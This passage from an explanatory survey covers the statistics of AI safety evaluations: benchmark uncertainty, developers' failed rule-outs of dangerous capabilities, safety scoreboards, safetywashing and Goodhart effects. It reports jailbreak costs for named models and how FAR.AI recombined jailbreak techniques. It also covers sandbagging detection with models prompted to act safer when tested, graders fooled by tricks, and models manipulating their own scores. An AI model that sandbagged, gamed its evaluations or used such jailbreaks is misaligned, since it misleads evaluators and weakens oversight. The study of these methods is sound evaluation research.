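A safety argument usually needs generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all questions similar to the benchmark's, since attackers don't limit themselves to the evaluator's items. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who claims that a new model is weaker than an older one could therefore be right about the benchmark scores without having enough evidence about the underlying ability. Even a precise estimate of generalized accuracy on multiple-choice virology questions would leave laboratory work untested.

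Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty together. With data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, though it needs more assumptions about the data. It also separates differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. The models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic problems, but they answered individual table problems more consistently. Inconsistency matters to a safety evaluator because an attacker can exploit it by trying again.

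Testing several capability areas creates a different statistical problem. Suppose a harmless model takes tests in eight areas, and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

About a third of harmless models would trigger at least one alarm. If the errors always occurred together, the figure would stay at 5%, so the real figure may lie in between.

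The usual statistical remedy is to demand stronger evidence in each area. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.625% per test brings the overall rate back to about 5%. But a test that catches a dangerous model 80% of the time at the 5% rate would catch it only about 50% of the time at the lower rate. Missing a dangerous model is usually worse than investigating a harmless one, so it is better to keep the 5% rate for each test and follow up every alarm with further testing. The Frontier Model Forum observes that, for the same reason, developers may choose to include too many models for further assessment.

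### Refusal rates and real use

For tests of safeguards, the aim is to estimate how much harmful material reaches users, which Yu and colleagues do by weighting unrefused requests by their prevalence. Their main table has an error in two of its four rows. It swaps the refusal rates and results of Claude 3 Haiku for sexual content and for violence or extremism, although the prevalences are correct. The detailed results in the appendix show that the model refused 80.6% of sexual requests and 84.8% of those about violence or extremism, so the 81% for violence in the sample menu above should be 85%. The corrected calculations are:

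- Sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115, or about 11,500 unrefused requests per million queries
- Violence or extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 = 0.0012, or about 1,200 per million

The refusal rates are only about four points apart, but the estimated exposure differs almost tenfold. Violence has the larger result in the main table, which could lead a developer to work on the wrong category first.

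The potential for harm also depends on how many people use a product. In their trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a standard for good support 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had about 14 times the potential for harm of Claude Sonnet 5, largely because they assumed ChatGPT had 59% of users and Claude 3%. The estimates are illustrative, and the researchers did not observe actual harm.

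Exposure is a poor guide to catastrophic risks. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be so rare that multiplying the failure rate by their prevalence gives a figure close to zero, yet one successful request could do more harm than all other failures combined. For such risks, a developer needs to know how much the model could help the few people who would try to cause that harm.

### When developers could no longer rule out danger

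Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6's biology abilities against a threshold it calls CBRN-4, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic reported that its automated benchmarks for this threshold were "largely saturated" and no longer gave meaningful evidence that a model was below it. It said this meant it could no longer rule out some abilities that might be needed to cross the threshold, but was not a sign of harm. The statement covers only biology because Anthropic does not run its own tests of chemical risks.

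Anthropic therefore relied mainly on experts and on trials with people. In one trial, 20 PhD biologists had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with access to the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

In another trial, experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Groups using Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Fewer errors mean more danger, and Anthropic's threshold for alarm was 1.8. It had lowered the threshold from 4.5 after further analysis and expert advice on how many errors would stop someone in practice. The change lets models improve further before they reach the threshold, but it did not affect the decision here because 6.6 is on the safe side of both figures.

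The trial is less useful for comparing models, because groups using the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 5.6 errors, had four days instead of three. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was less clear than it wanted and that it had limited understanding of the people who might pose the threat.

The evidence on autonomous AI research was thinner. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had decided in advance that it could easily rule out this capability, so the company relied on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None believed the model, with current or near-future tools, could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, though some thought sufficiently powerful tools would make this possible. The employees knew the work well, but their employer wanted to release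 the model.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under its existing protections, but he argued that the formal tests were no longer very informative and that the system for making release decisions had broken down. He thought other developers' systems were worse. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic has since adopted a February 2026 policy that puts less weight on strict rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

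By contrast, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

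At that point, OpenAI had not claimed that Astra was that capable. It gathered more evidence, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The failed rule-out had given the company about three and a half weeks' warning. For Claude Opus 4.6, further evidence supported the conclusion that the model was below the biological threshold. Since a failed rule-out can lead to either result, it proves neither danger nor safety, and the developer needs further testing to tell which it is.

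### High scores and laboratory work

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average. If that score translated directly into practical help, novices using a comparable model should do far better in a laboratory than novices without one.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the process of producing a virus. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. About four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of the 76 others (6.6%).

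With so few successes, the result is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6, which would nearly double the success rate. A trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if the models raised the rate to about 22%, more than three times that of the internet group. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

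The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models for novices like these. It also weakens the inference from a high benchmark score to practical help. A novice has to notice the problem and correct it by hand, while a model taking the test chooses among statements it is given. The trial does not weaken the inference from a low score to a lack of useful knowledge, because it did not compare strong models with weak ones.

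### What European rules ask of evaluators

Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the European Union's code of practice deals with several of these problems. It requires developers who sign the code to ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimise the risk that a model's abilities go undetected, including through deliberate underperformance. Their elicitation has to match what the relevant attackers could achieve, and their test tools and scaffolding should match how they expect people to use the model.

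The appendix also covers tests of how well safeguards work, and it requires qualified evaluation teams with enough time, computing power and access to the model. It sets no pass mark for any benchmark. Developers must define their own acceptable risk levels elsewhere in their safety frameworks, so two companies could follow the same testing rules but accept different levels of risk.

Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they have searched for suitable ones and found none, or the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. Comparison with an earlier model is therefore both a form of evidence and a way to avoid outside testing.

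## Combining several areas into one safety score

Safety cases cover one risk at a time, and readers can struggle to compare different developers' cases. A safety scoreboard is a public table that ranks or grades models by safety-related scores. It makes comparison easy by combining results from several areas into a number or a letter. Its organisers choose the tests, put the results on a common scale, and decide how to weight and combine them. Each of these choices can change which model comes first.

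### From test results to a ranking

Before combining scores, the organisers have to make sure that they all rise with safety or all fall with it. A high refusal rate on harmful requests is good and a high deception rate is bad, so they subtract one of the two from 100.

They also have to consider how widely the scores vary. Suppose model X scores 98 on a refusal test and 50 on an honesty test, while model Y scores 90 and 60. Their averages are 74 and 75, so Y leads. But the models on this scoreboard all score between 90 and 98 for refusal and between 20 and 80 for honesty, which gives the honesty test far more influence on the ranking. To even this out, the organisers could rescale each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100:

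rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

X now has 100 for refusal and 50 for honesty, an average of 75. Y has 0 and 67, an average of 33, so X leads. Then a weak model joins the scoreboard with raw scores of 10 for refusal and 40 for honesty. This widens the refusal scale, which raises Y's refusal score to 91 and its average to 79. Y overtakes X again, although neither model has changed. Fixed end points, such as 0% and 100% of requests refused, prevent these reversals, but the honesty test still has extra influence.

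Weights can have several layers, which makes their effect hard to see. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made risk identification 25% of a larger score in its grading sheet *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Open-ended searches for unknown risks made up a fifth of that, or 5% of the total. OpenAI got 3% for these searches, and the other four companies on the sheet got nothing. A company could therefore ignore unknown risks and lose only five points out of 100.

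Missing results cause a different distortion. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, which announced a site that collects benchmarks relevant to AI takeover, says that nobody knows how the latest models score on many leading tests, and that RepliBench had gone almost a year without a new run. If the combined score averages only the available scores, a model with 95 in four areas and no result in the fifth gets 95 overall, even if it would have scored 40 in the fifth.

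### Average, minimum and pass mark

In a hypothetical example, evaluators send two models harmful requests in five areas and record the percentage each model refuses. Model A refuses 95% of requests in each of hacking, chemistry, fraud and self-harm, but only 40% in biology. Model B refuses 80% in every area.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84 | 80 | A |
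| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together) | 79.9 | 80 | B, barely |
| Minimum | 40 | 80 | B |
| Pass mark of 70 in every area | Fail | Pass | B |

The average suits cases where harmful requests are spread evenly across the areas and do equal damage. Model A then answers 16% of them and model B answers 20%, so A is safer. The minimum is the right rule when an attacker can choose the weakest area. Such an attacker will use A for biology, where it answers 60% of requests, compared with B's 20%.

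The minimum has drawbacks too. It doesn't rise when a developer improves other areas, and it counts a 40 for copyright the same as a 40 for biology. Measurement error also tends to lower it. If a model's true score is 80 in all five areas and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest of the five results will average about 76.5. With ten areas it will average about 75.4, so testing more areas tends to lower the same model's score.

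Pass marks let evaluators demand more where failure would do more harm, for example 99 in biology and 80 in fraud. Developers' own safety policies have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve of them, describes thresholds at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new protections. But someone has to justify each pass mark, and a model just below the mark gets the same result as one far below it. Pass marks also don't rank the models that pass, though this hardly matters for a release decision, which is yes or no.

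### What public scoreboards combine

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, uses a plain average for its Risk Index. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the six tests it had at launch:

- how useful a model is for answering biology questions that have harmful as well as harmless uses
- how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get past a model's safeguards
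- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
- how easily pressure makes it give deliberately false answers
- whether it deceives and exploits others in text-based scenarios
- whether it takes harmful actions in text-based adventure games

The index runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at launch, 33.6. Each of the six tests counts equally, so a 30-point drop in overconfidence lowers the index by five points, the same as a 30-point drop in usefulness for risky biology. A third of the index came from behaviour in text-based games and scenarios, and none of the tests was specifically about cyber offence. The score has no unit and isn't the probability of any particular harm, so readers can use it to rank models but not to judge whether the best of them is safe enough.

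FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the dollar cost of breaking a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers split known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and they estimate how much an attacker with their tools would spend to find one.

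A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain the researchers tested cost $58, and one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Because that figure is a lower bound, averaging it with the others would make little sense.

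FAR.AI looks at the weakest case across whole models as well as across domains. An attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so safety across the industry depends heavily on the least secure capable models within reach. FAR.AI therefore published a minimum standard alongside the ranking, made up of attacks that at least some developers already defend against. The dollar figures assume a low-effort attacker, and experts might find many more vulnerabilities. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it describes the leaderboard as a floor rather than a certificate of safety.

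How hard a model is to jailbreak shows how strong its safeguards are, but the danger also depends on what the model can do once they fail. The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring index measures both for models from 15 developers, separately in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It highlights a model if no other is both more capable and less safe. In its third-quarter 2025 results, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

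One simple combined score multiplies a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model with a capability of 90 that answers 5% of harmful requests scores 4.5, and one with a capability of 30 that answers 40% scores 12, so the less capable model looks riskier. This ranking is only as reliable as the models' safeguards, because a universal jailbreak that removed both models' refusals would change the scores to 90 and 30 and make the more capable model look riskier.

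AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, grades models in words, using prompts that the consortium keeps hidden. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes an early version of the consortium's safety tests. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" under standard use, but safety fell for every model tested with jailbreaks. A buyer who sees only "Very Good" could easily assume that the grade covers deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI also cites studies in which training that improved one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A single grade can stay the same when one quality improves and others get worse.

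The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies, unlike the scoreboards above, which assess models. In the July edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as protection for whistleblowers and outside testing before release. They graded each company in six domains, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged the grades.

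Anthropic came first with a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. That grade includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind came third, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models whose safeguards FAR.AI broke cheaply. These results are compatible because a company can have better policies than most of its competitors and still release a model with weak safeguards.

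Mistral, a French developer, came last. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it objects that the index penalises open-weight models, whose business users can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable complaint about tests of a model's built-in refusals, but a less convincing answer to the institute's criticism that Mistral has no full safety framework, since a company can publish one whatever kind of model it releases.

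### How much of a safety score is general capability?

Combining tests can also mislead if many of them measure the same underlying ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They use "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. Their method has four steps:

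1. Collect models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU and mathematics problems, and rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible.
3. Use those weights to calculate one capability score for each model.
4. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the two rankings agree.

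In symbols, if z is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and w is that benchmark's weight:

capability scoreᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Among 26 chat models, this single score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. The researchers reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, which gave the following correlations:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
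|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −0.50 |
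| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA and ETHICS are hard to tell apart from tests of general ability. A scoreboard that averaged the first four tests in the table would mostly rank models by capability. TruthfulQA scores tend to rise with capability and WMDP scores tend to fall, so a scoreboard that averaged those two might give a much stronger model about the same total as a weaker one.

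The choice of formula can make the difference. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. For answers scored as right or wrong, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

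Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time. It is slightly overconfident, but its score is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, which is much better because lower scores are better. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores, but 0.20 with a measure based on the calibration part alone.

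They advise benchmark authors to report the correlation with capability and to look for safety properties that don't simply follow from capability. Developers should claim better safety only when safety has improved more than the gain in capability would explain. An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful. But a high correlation does suggest that the problem will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere.

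A high correlation may also be harmless if the slope is shallow, meaning that scores barely rise as models become more capable. Suppose safety scores rise from 90.0 for the weakest model to 90.9 for the strongest, without any change in the order. The Spearman correlation is a perfect 1, but nobody could advertise a gain of 0.9 points as a breakthrough, and a safety method that added five points would stand out. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the work, the reader nostalgebraist pointed out that the slope of a fitted line is:

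slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores)

Given the correlation, the slope adds information only about the spread of scores, so reporting the spread directly would be clearer. The co-author adamk largely agreed, but noted that scores can also be close together for reasons unrelated to a test's quality, such as saturation.

Another reader, shash42, raised the more serious objection that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect how developers built past models rather than what the benchmark measures. Someone could also lower the correlation by choosing which models to include. adamk accepted that the correlations don't show causation and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical first check. The summary itself reports that TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability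 among weaker models, and predicts the same pattern for sycophancy. The figures in the table describe models from 2024 and earlier, so researchers need to recalculate them for current ones.

### Item response theory

Two studies from 2026 examine a related assumption, that safety tests share a common property which an average can capture. Neither recalculates the correlations with capability. Both use item response theory, a method that designers of school and university exams developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes an item as:

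P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models just above the difficulty from those just below it. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes 50% of the time. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if *a* is 1, and 95% of the time if *a* is 3. On a safety test, a pass usually means a safe answer, so "ability" may be a tendency, such as how readily the model refuses.

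A plain percentage gives every item the same weight, but some items reveal more than others. The information an item provides about a model is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A test item provides the most information about a model when the model has a 50% chance of passing it. An item that the model passes 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much. Evaluators can save money by choosing informative items for each model. The same effect explains why a saturated benchmark with hundreds of items may barely separate the leading models.

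### Which safety tests belong together

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Complete responses to all eight were available for 169 models, and 134 of those also had a valid score on every item. For these 134, the researchers estimated a separate ability on each benchmark and looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the pattern. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%:

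- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which all test whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also covers OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, but with the opposite sign.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
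- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench and a health benchmark called Health-ORSC. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

Averaging HarmBench and SORRY-Bench makes sense, because models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. Adding OR-Bench-Hard is a problem, because models that do well on the other two tend to do badly on it. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, and only one tests excessive refusal. A model that refuses everything would score 100 on each of those five and 0 on the one for excessive refusal, an average of 83. A more useful model that handles 80% of the requests correctly on all six would average only 80.

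Benchmark labels were a poor guide to the groups. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal, but neither belongs to the refusal factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight that use text matching to score replies, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method rather than a kind of harm. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether there are two factors or three. The evidence against a single safety factor is much stronger. They recommend reporting separate abilities, justifying the weights in any combined score and checking whether a new benchmark adds anything to the existing ones.

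Even a single benchmark can mix several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five sets of tests. Four of the sets might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of those four, the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so these sets are saturated. Only the scores on HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%, still varied enough for detailed analysis.

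If HarmBench measured one tendency, a single ability per model should predict the model's answers about as well as several abilities could. The auditors tested this by hiding a fifth of the answers and predicting them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is higher when a forecast gives the real outcome a lower probability. The best version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The typical probability given to the real outcome (a geometric mean) therefore rose from about 72% to about 77%.

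Copyright items caused much of the division. Whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends largely on whether it memorised them in training, which has little to do with whether it will help someone make a weapon. When Stewart and colleagues removed those items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly (log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293), so HarmBench without copyright is much closer to a test of one thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues probably used a version without copyright items, since theirs had 296 items and removing copyright from the audit's 398 leaves 298.

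Combining different kinds of request in one score can also affect comparisons between developers. The auditors matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall refusal ability and found 13 items on which the two groups still passed at different rates. When they matched the models separately for each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. This suggests that most of the differences came from combining unlike requests in one score, although the closer matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies. The sample was small, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic. Two language models graded the answers, and an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect score.

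These problems can spread from one scoreboard to another. The indicators that the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers include HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, so a song lyric that a model memorised could slightly change a company's safety grade.

### Finding suspicious patterns of answers

Item response theory can also help detect sandbagging. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely the pattern is for a model of that ability. Exam boards use similar statistics to look for cheating.

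Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. This made the models imitate a system that looks safer in tests than it is in use, rather than one that hides a dangerous skill. The researchers set the alarm to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It caught only 35% of runs in which a model was more cautious on every item, because the answers resembled those of a model that really is stricter.

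To catch this uniform caution, the researchers compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. This second check caught 84% of the uniform cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of case. The second check needs an undistorted earlier estimate, which an evaluator won't have for a new model or for one that has always behaved differently in tests.

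The value of an alarm also depends on how common sandbagging is. If 50 models in 1,000 were selectively cautious, the person-fit check would catch about 45 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. Only about a third of the alarms would be correct, so evaluators would need to investigate each one before accusing a developer or discarding a score. The researchers used prompts to make the models sandbag, and a model trained to evade the checks could be much harder to catch.

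## Why a score weakens when people optimise for it

A badly combined score can mislead readers even when nobody is trying to raise it. Developers usually try to raise their scores, because customers, journalists and regulators look at the results. This can weaken a score in several ways, some of which involve no cheating.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the goal someone wants to achieve from the metric, the number that stands in for it. They describe four ways that optimising the metric makes it stop tracking the goal, and note that these often occur together.

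Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on an honesty benchmark and releases the one with the highest score. That version is probably more honest than most of the others, but it probably also got lucky on some items, so its score overstates its honesty. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the effect belongs under Goodhart's law, since the name suggests an unexpected failure and ordinary error is expected.

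In extremal Goodhart, the metric is correlated with the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Suppose the answer key for 200 biology questions contains eight mistakes. Among ordinary models, a higher score means more knowledge. But a model that knew everything would score 96%, so one that scores 99% must have matched at least six of the wrong answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional error as the easiest kind to handle, since standard statistics can correct for it. Extremal error is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the metric and the goal changes suddenly.

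Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and a developer who then makes the answers longer raises the score without improving them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Similarly, if a developer drills a model on the multiple-choice format, its scores may rise on every multiple-choice test in a benchmark menu, and agreement between those tests is then weaker evidence of the abilities they were meant to measure.

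Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. Suppose a regulator exempts models that score below 20% on a hacking test from further checks. A developer could keep its model's score below 20% by giving it two minutes per task, when an attacker would allow two hours. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, where officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the money. The second party could also be the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this from the models it studied, but warned that more capable ones might manipulate their own scores.

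### Picking the best of ten

Simple arithmetic shows how large the regressional effect can be. Assume that each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error:

score = quality + error

Suppose quality varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the error in their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points, which is about the error on a 200-item benchmark at a score of 75%. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

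The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore about 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points above the average candidate's. Quality accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the variance in scores, so on average 64% of the winner's lead is real:

gain in quality = 0.64 × 7.7 ≈ 4.9 points

The other 2.8 points are luck. If the average candidate scores 70, the winner will score about 77.7, but its true quality will be about 74.9. If the developer needed a quality of 75, the winner would seem to pass comfortably but would, on average, fall just short.

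Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, because a candidate picked at random would bring no expected gain, but reporting 77.7 as its quality is a mistake. To estimate that quality, the developer could multiply the winner's lead over the average candidate by 0.64, if it knows how much quality and error vary, or test the winner once on new items, where its expected score is 74.9. A longer test also helps. With 800 items instead of 200, the error halves to 1.5 points, the winner is about 5.8 points better than the average candidate, and its score overstates its quality by only 0.8.

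### When more selection stops helping

When scoring errors are normally distributed, testing more candidates keeps improving the quality of the top scorer, though the gap between its score and its quality widens. That improvement depends on extreme errors being very rare. In a hypothetical alternative, one candidate in 1,000 has learned a trick that fools the automatic grader and adds 40 points to its score, whatever its quality.

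| Candidates tested | Gain in score, normal error | Gain in quality, normal error | Gain in quality if 1 in 1,000 has the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 4.4 |

Among 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one has the trick is 63%, and one that does almost always wins. The winner is therefore worse, on average, than if the developer had tested only 100. Few developers have 1,000 finished models to choose from, but training that uses a benchmark's score as a reward can compare far more than 1,000 answers.

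Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for reward models, which learn to predict human ratings so that developers can train other models on the predictions. In one analysis, they keep only the candidates that score above a threshold and then raise the threshold indefinitely. If the error is independent of quality and has thin enough tails, as normal error does, the survivors' average quality keeps rising for as long as better candidates exist. If the error has much heavier tails than quality, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than extreme quality, the survivors' average quality falls back to that of an unselected candidate, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches the compatible result that metric and goal are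 negatively correlated among the top scores when error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

A benchmark score between 0 and 100 can't strictly have heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded quantity can behave as if it had them over its range. The grader trick is a milder case, because with far more than 1,000 candidates, the developer would be choosing among many that all had the trick, and quality would slowly rise again.

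The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, which on its own would be reassuring. But in earlier experiments, true quality fell when developers optimised too hard for small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of quality. When errors depend on quality, optimisation can fail even if the tails are light. If scores are much noisier for middling candidates than for very good or very bad ones, almost all the candidates above a high enough threshold will be middling ones with lucky scores. To know whether more optimisation is safe, an evaluator therefore has to inspect the top-scoring candidates' answers, because the scores alone don't show how the errors arose.

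### Overfitting a hidden test

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its items or even seeing the answers. They only need the organisers to report a score after each submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on machine-learning competitions, where teams submit lists of answers and a public leaderboard shows how well each list did. For a test of yes-or-no items, the attack goes as follows:

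1. Fill in many answer sheets at random.
2. Submit each one and note its score.
3. Throw away the sheets that scored below 50%.
4. For each item, give the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave.

Every remaining sheet did well by luck, so each agrees with the hidden key slightly more often than chance. The majority vote adds up those slight agreements. On a test of 200 items, 100 random sheets should be enough to produce a final sheet that scores about 65%. That sheet would score 50% on new items, because it contains no knowledge of the subject.

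An honest developer does a weaker version of the same thing by keeping only the changes that raise the score. Each decision fits the model a little more closely to the particular items in the test. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because the developer bases later changes on earlier scores.

Its worst case is much more severe than ordinary measurement error. Suppose a developer fixes *k* models before seeing any scores and tests them all on *n* items. With 95% confidence, every score will lie within this distance of the model's true accuracy:

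margin = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n)

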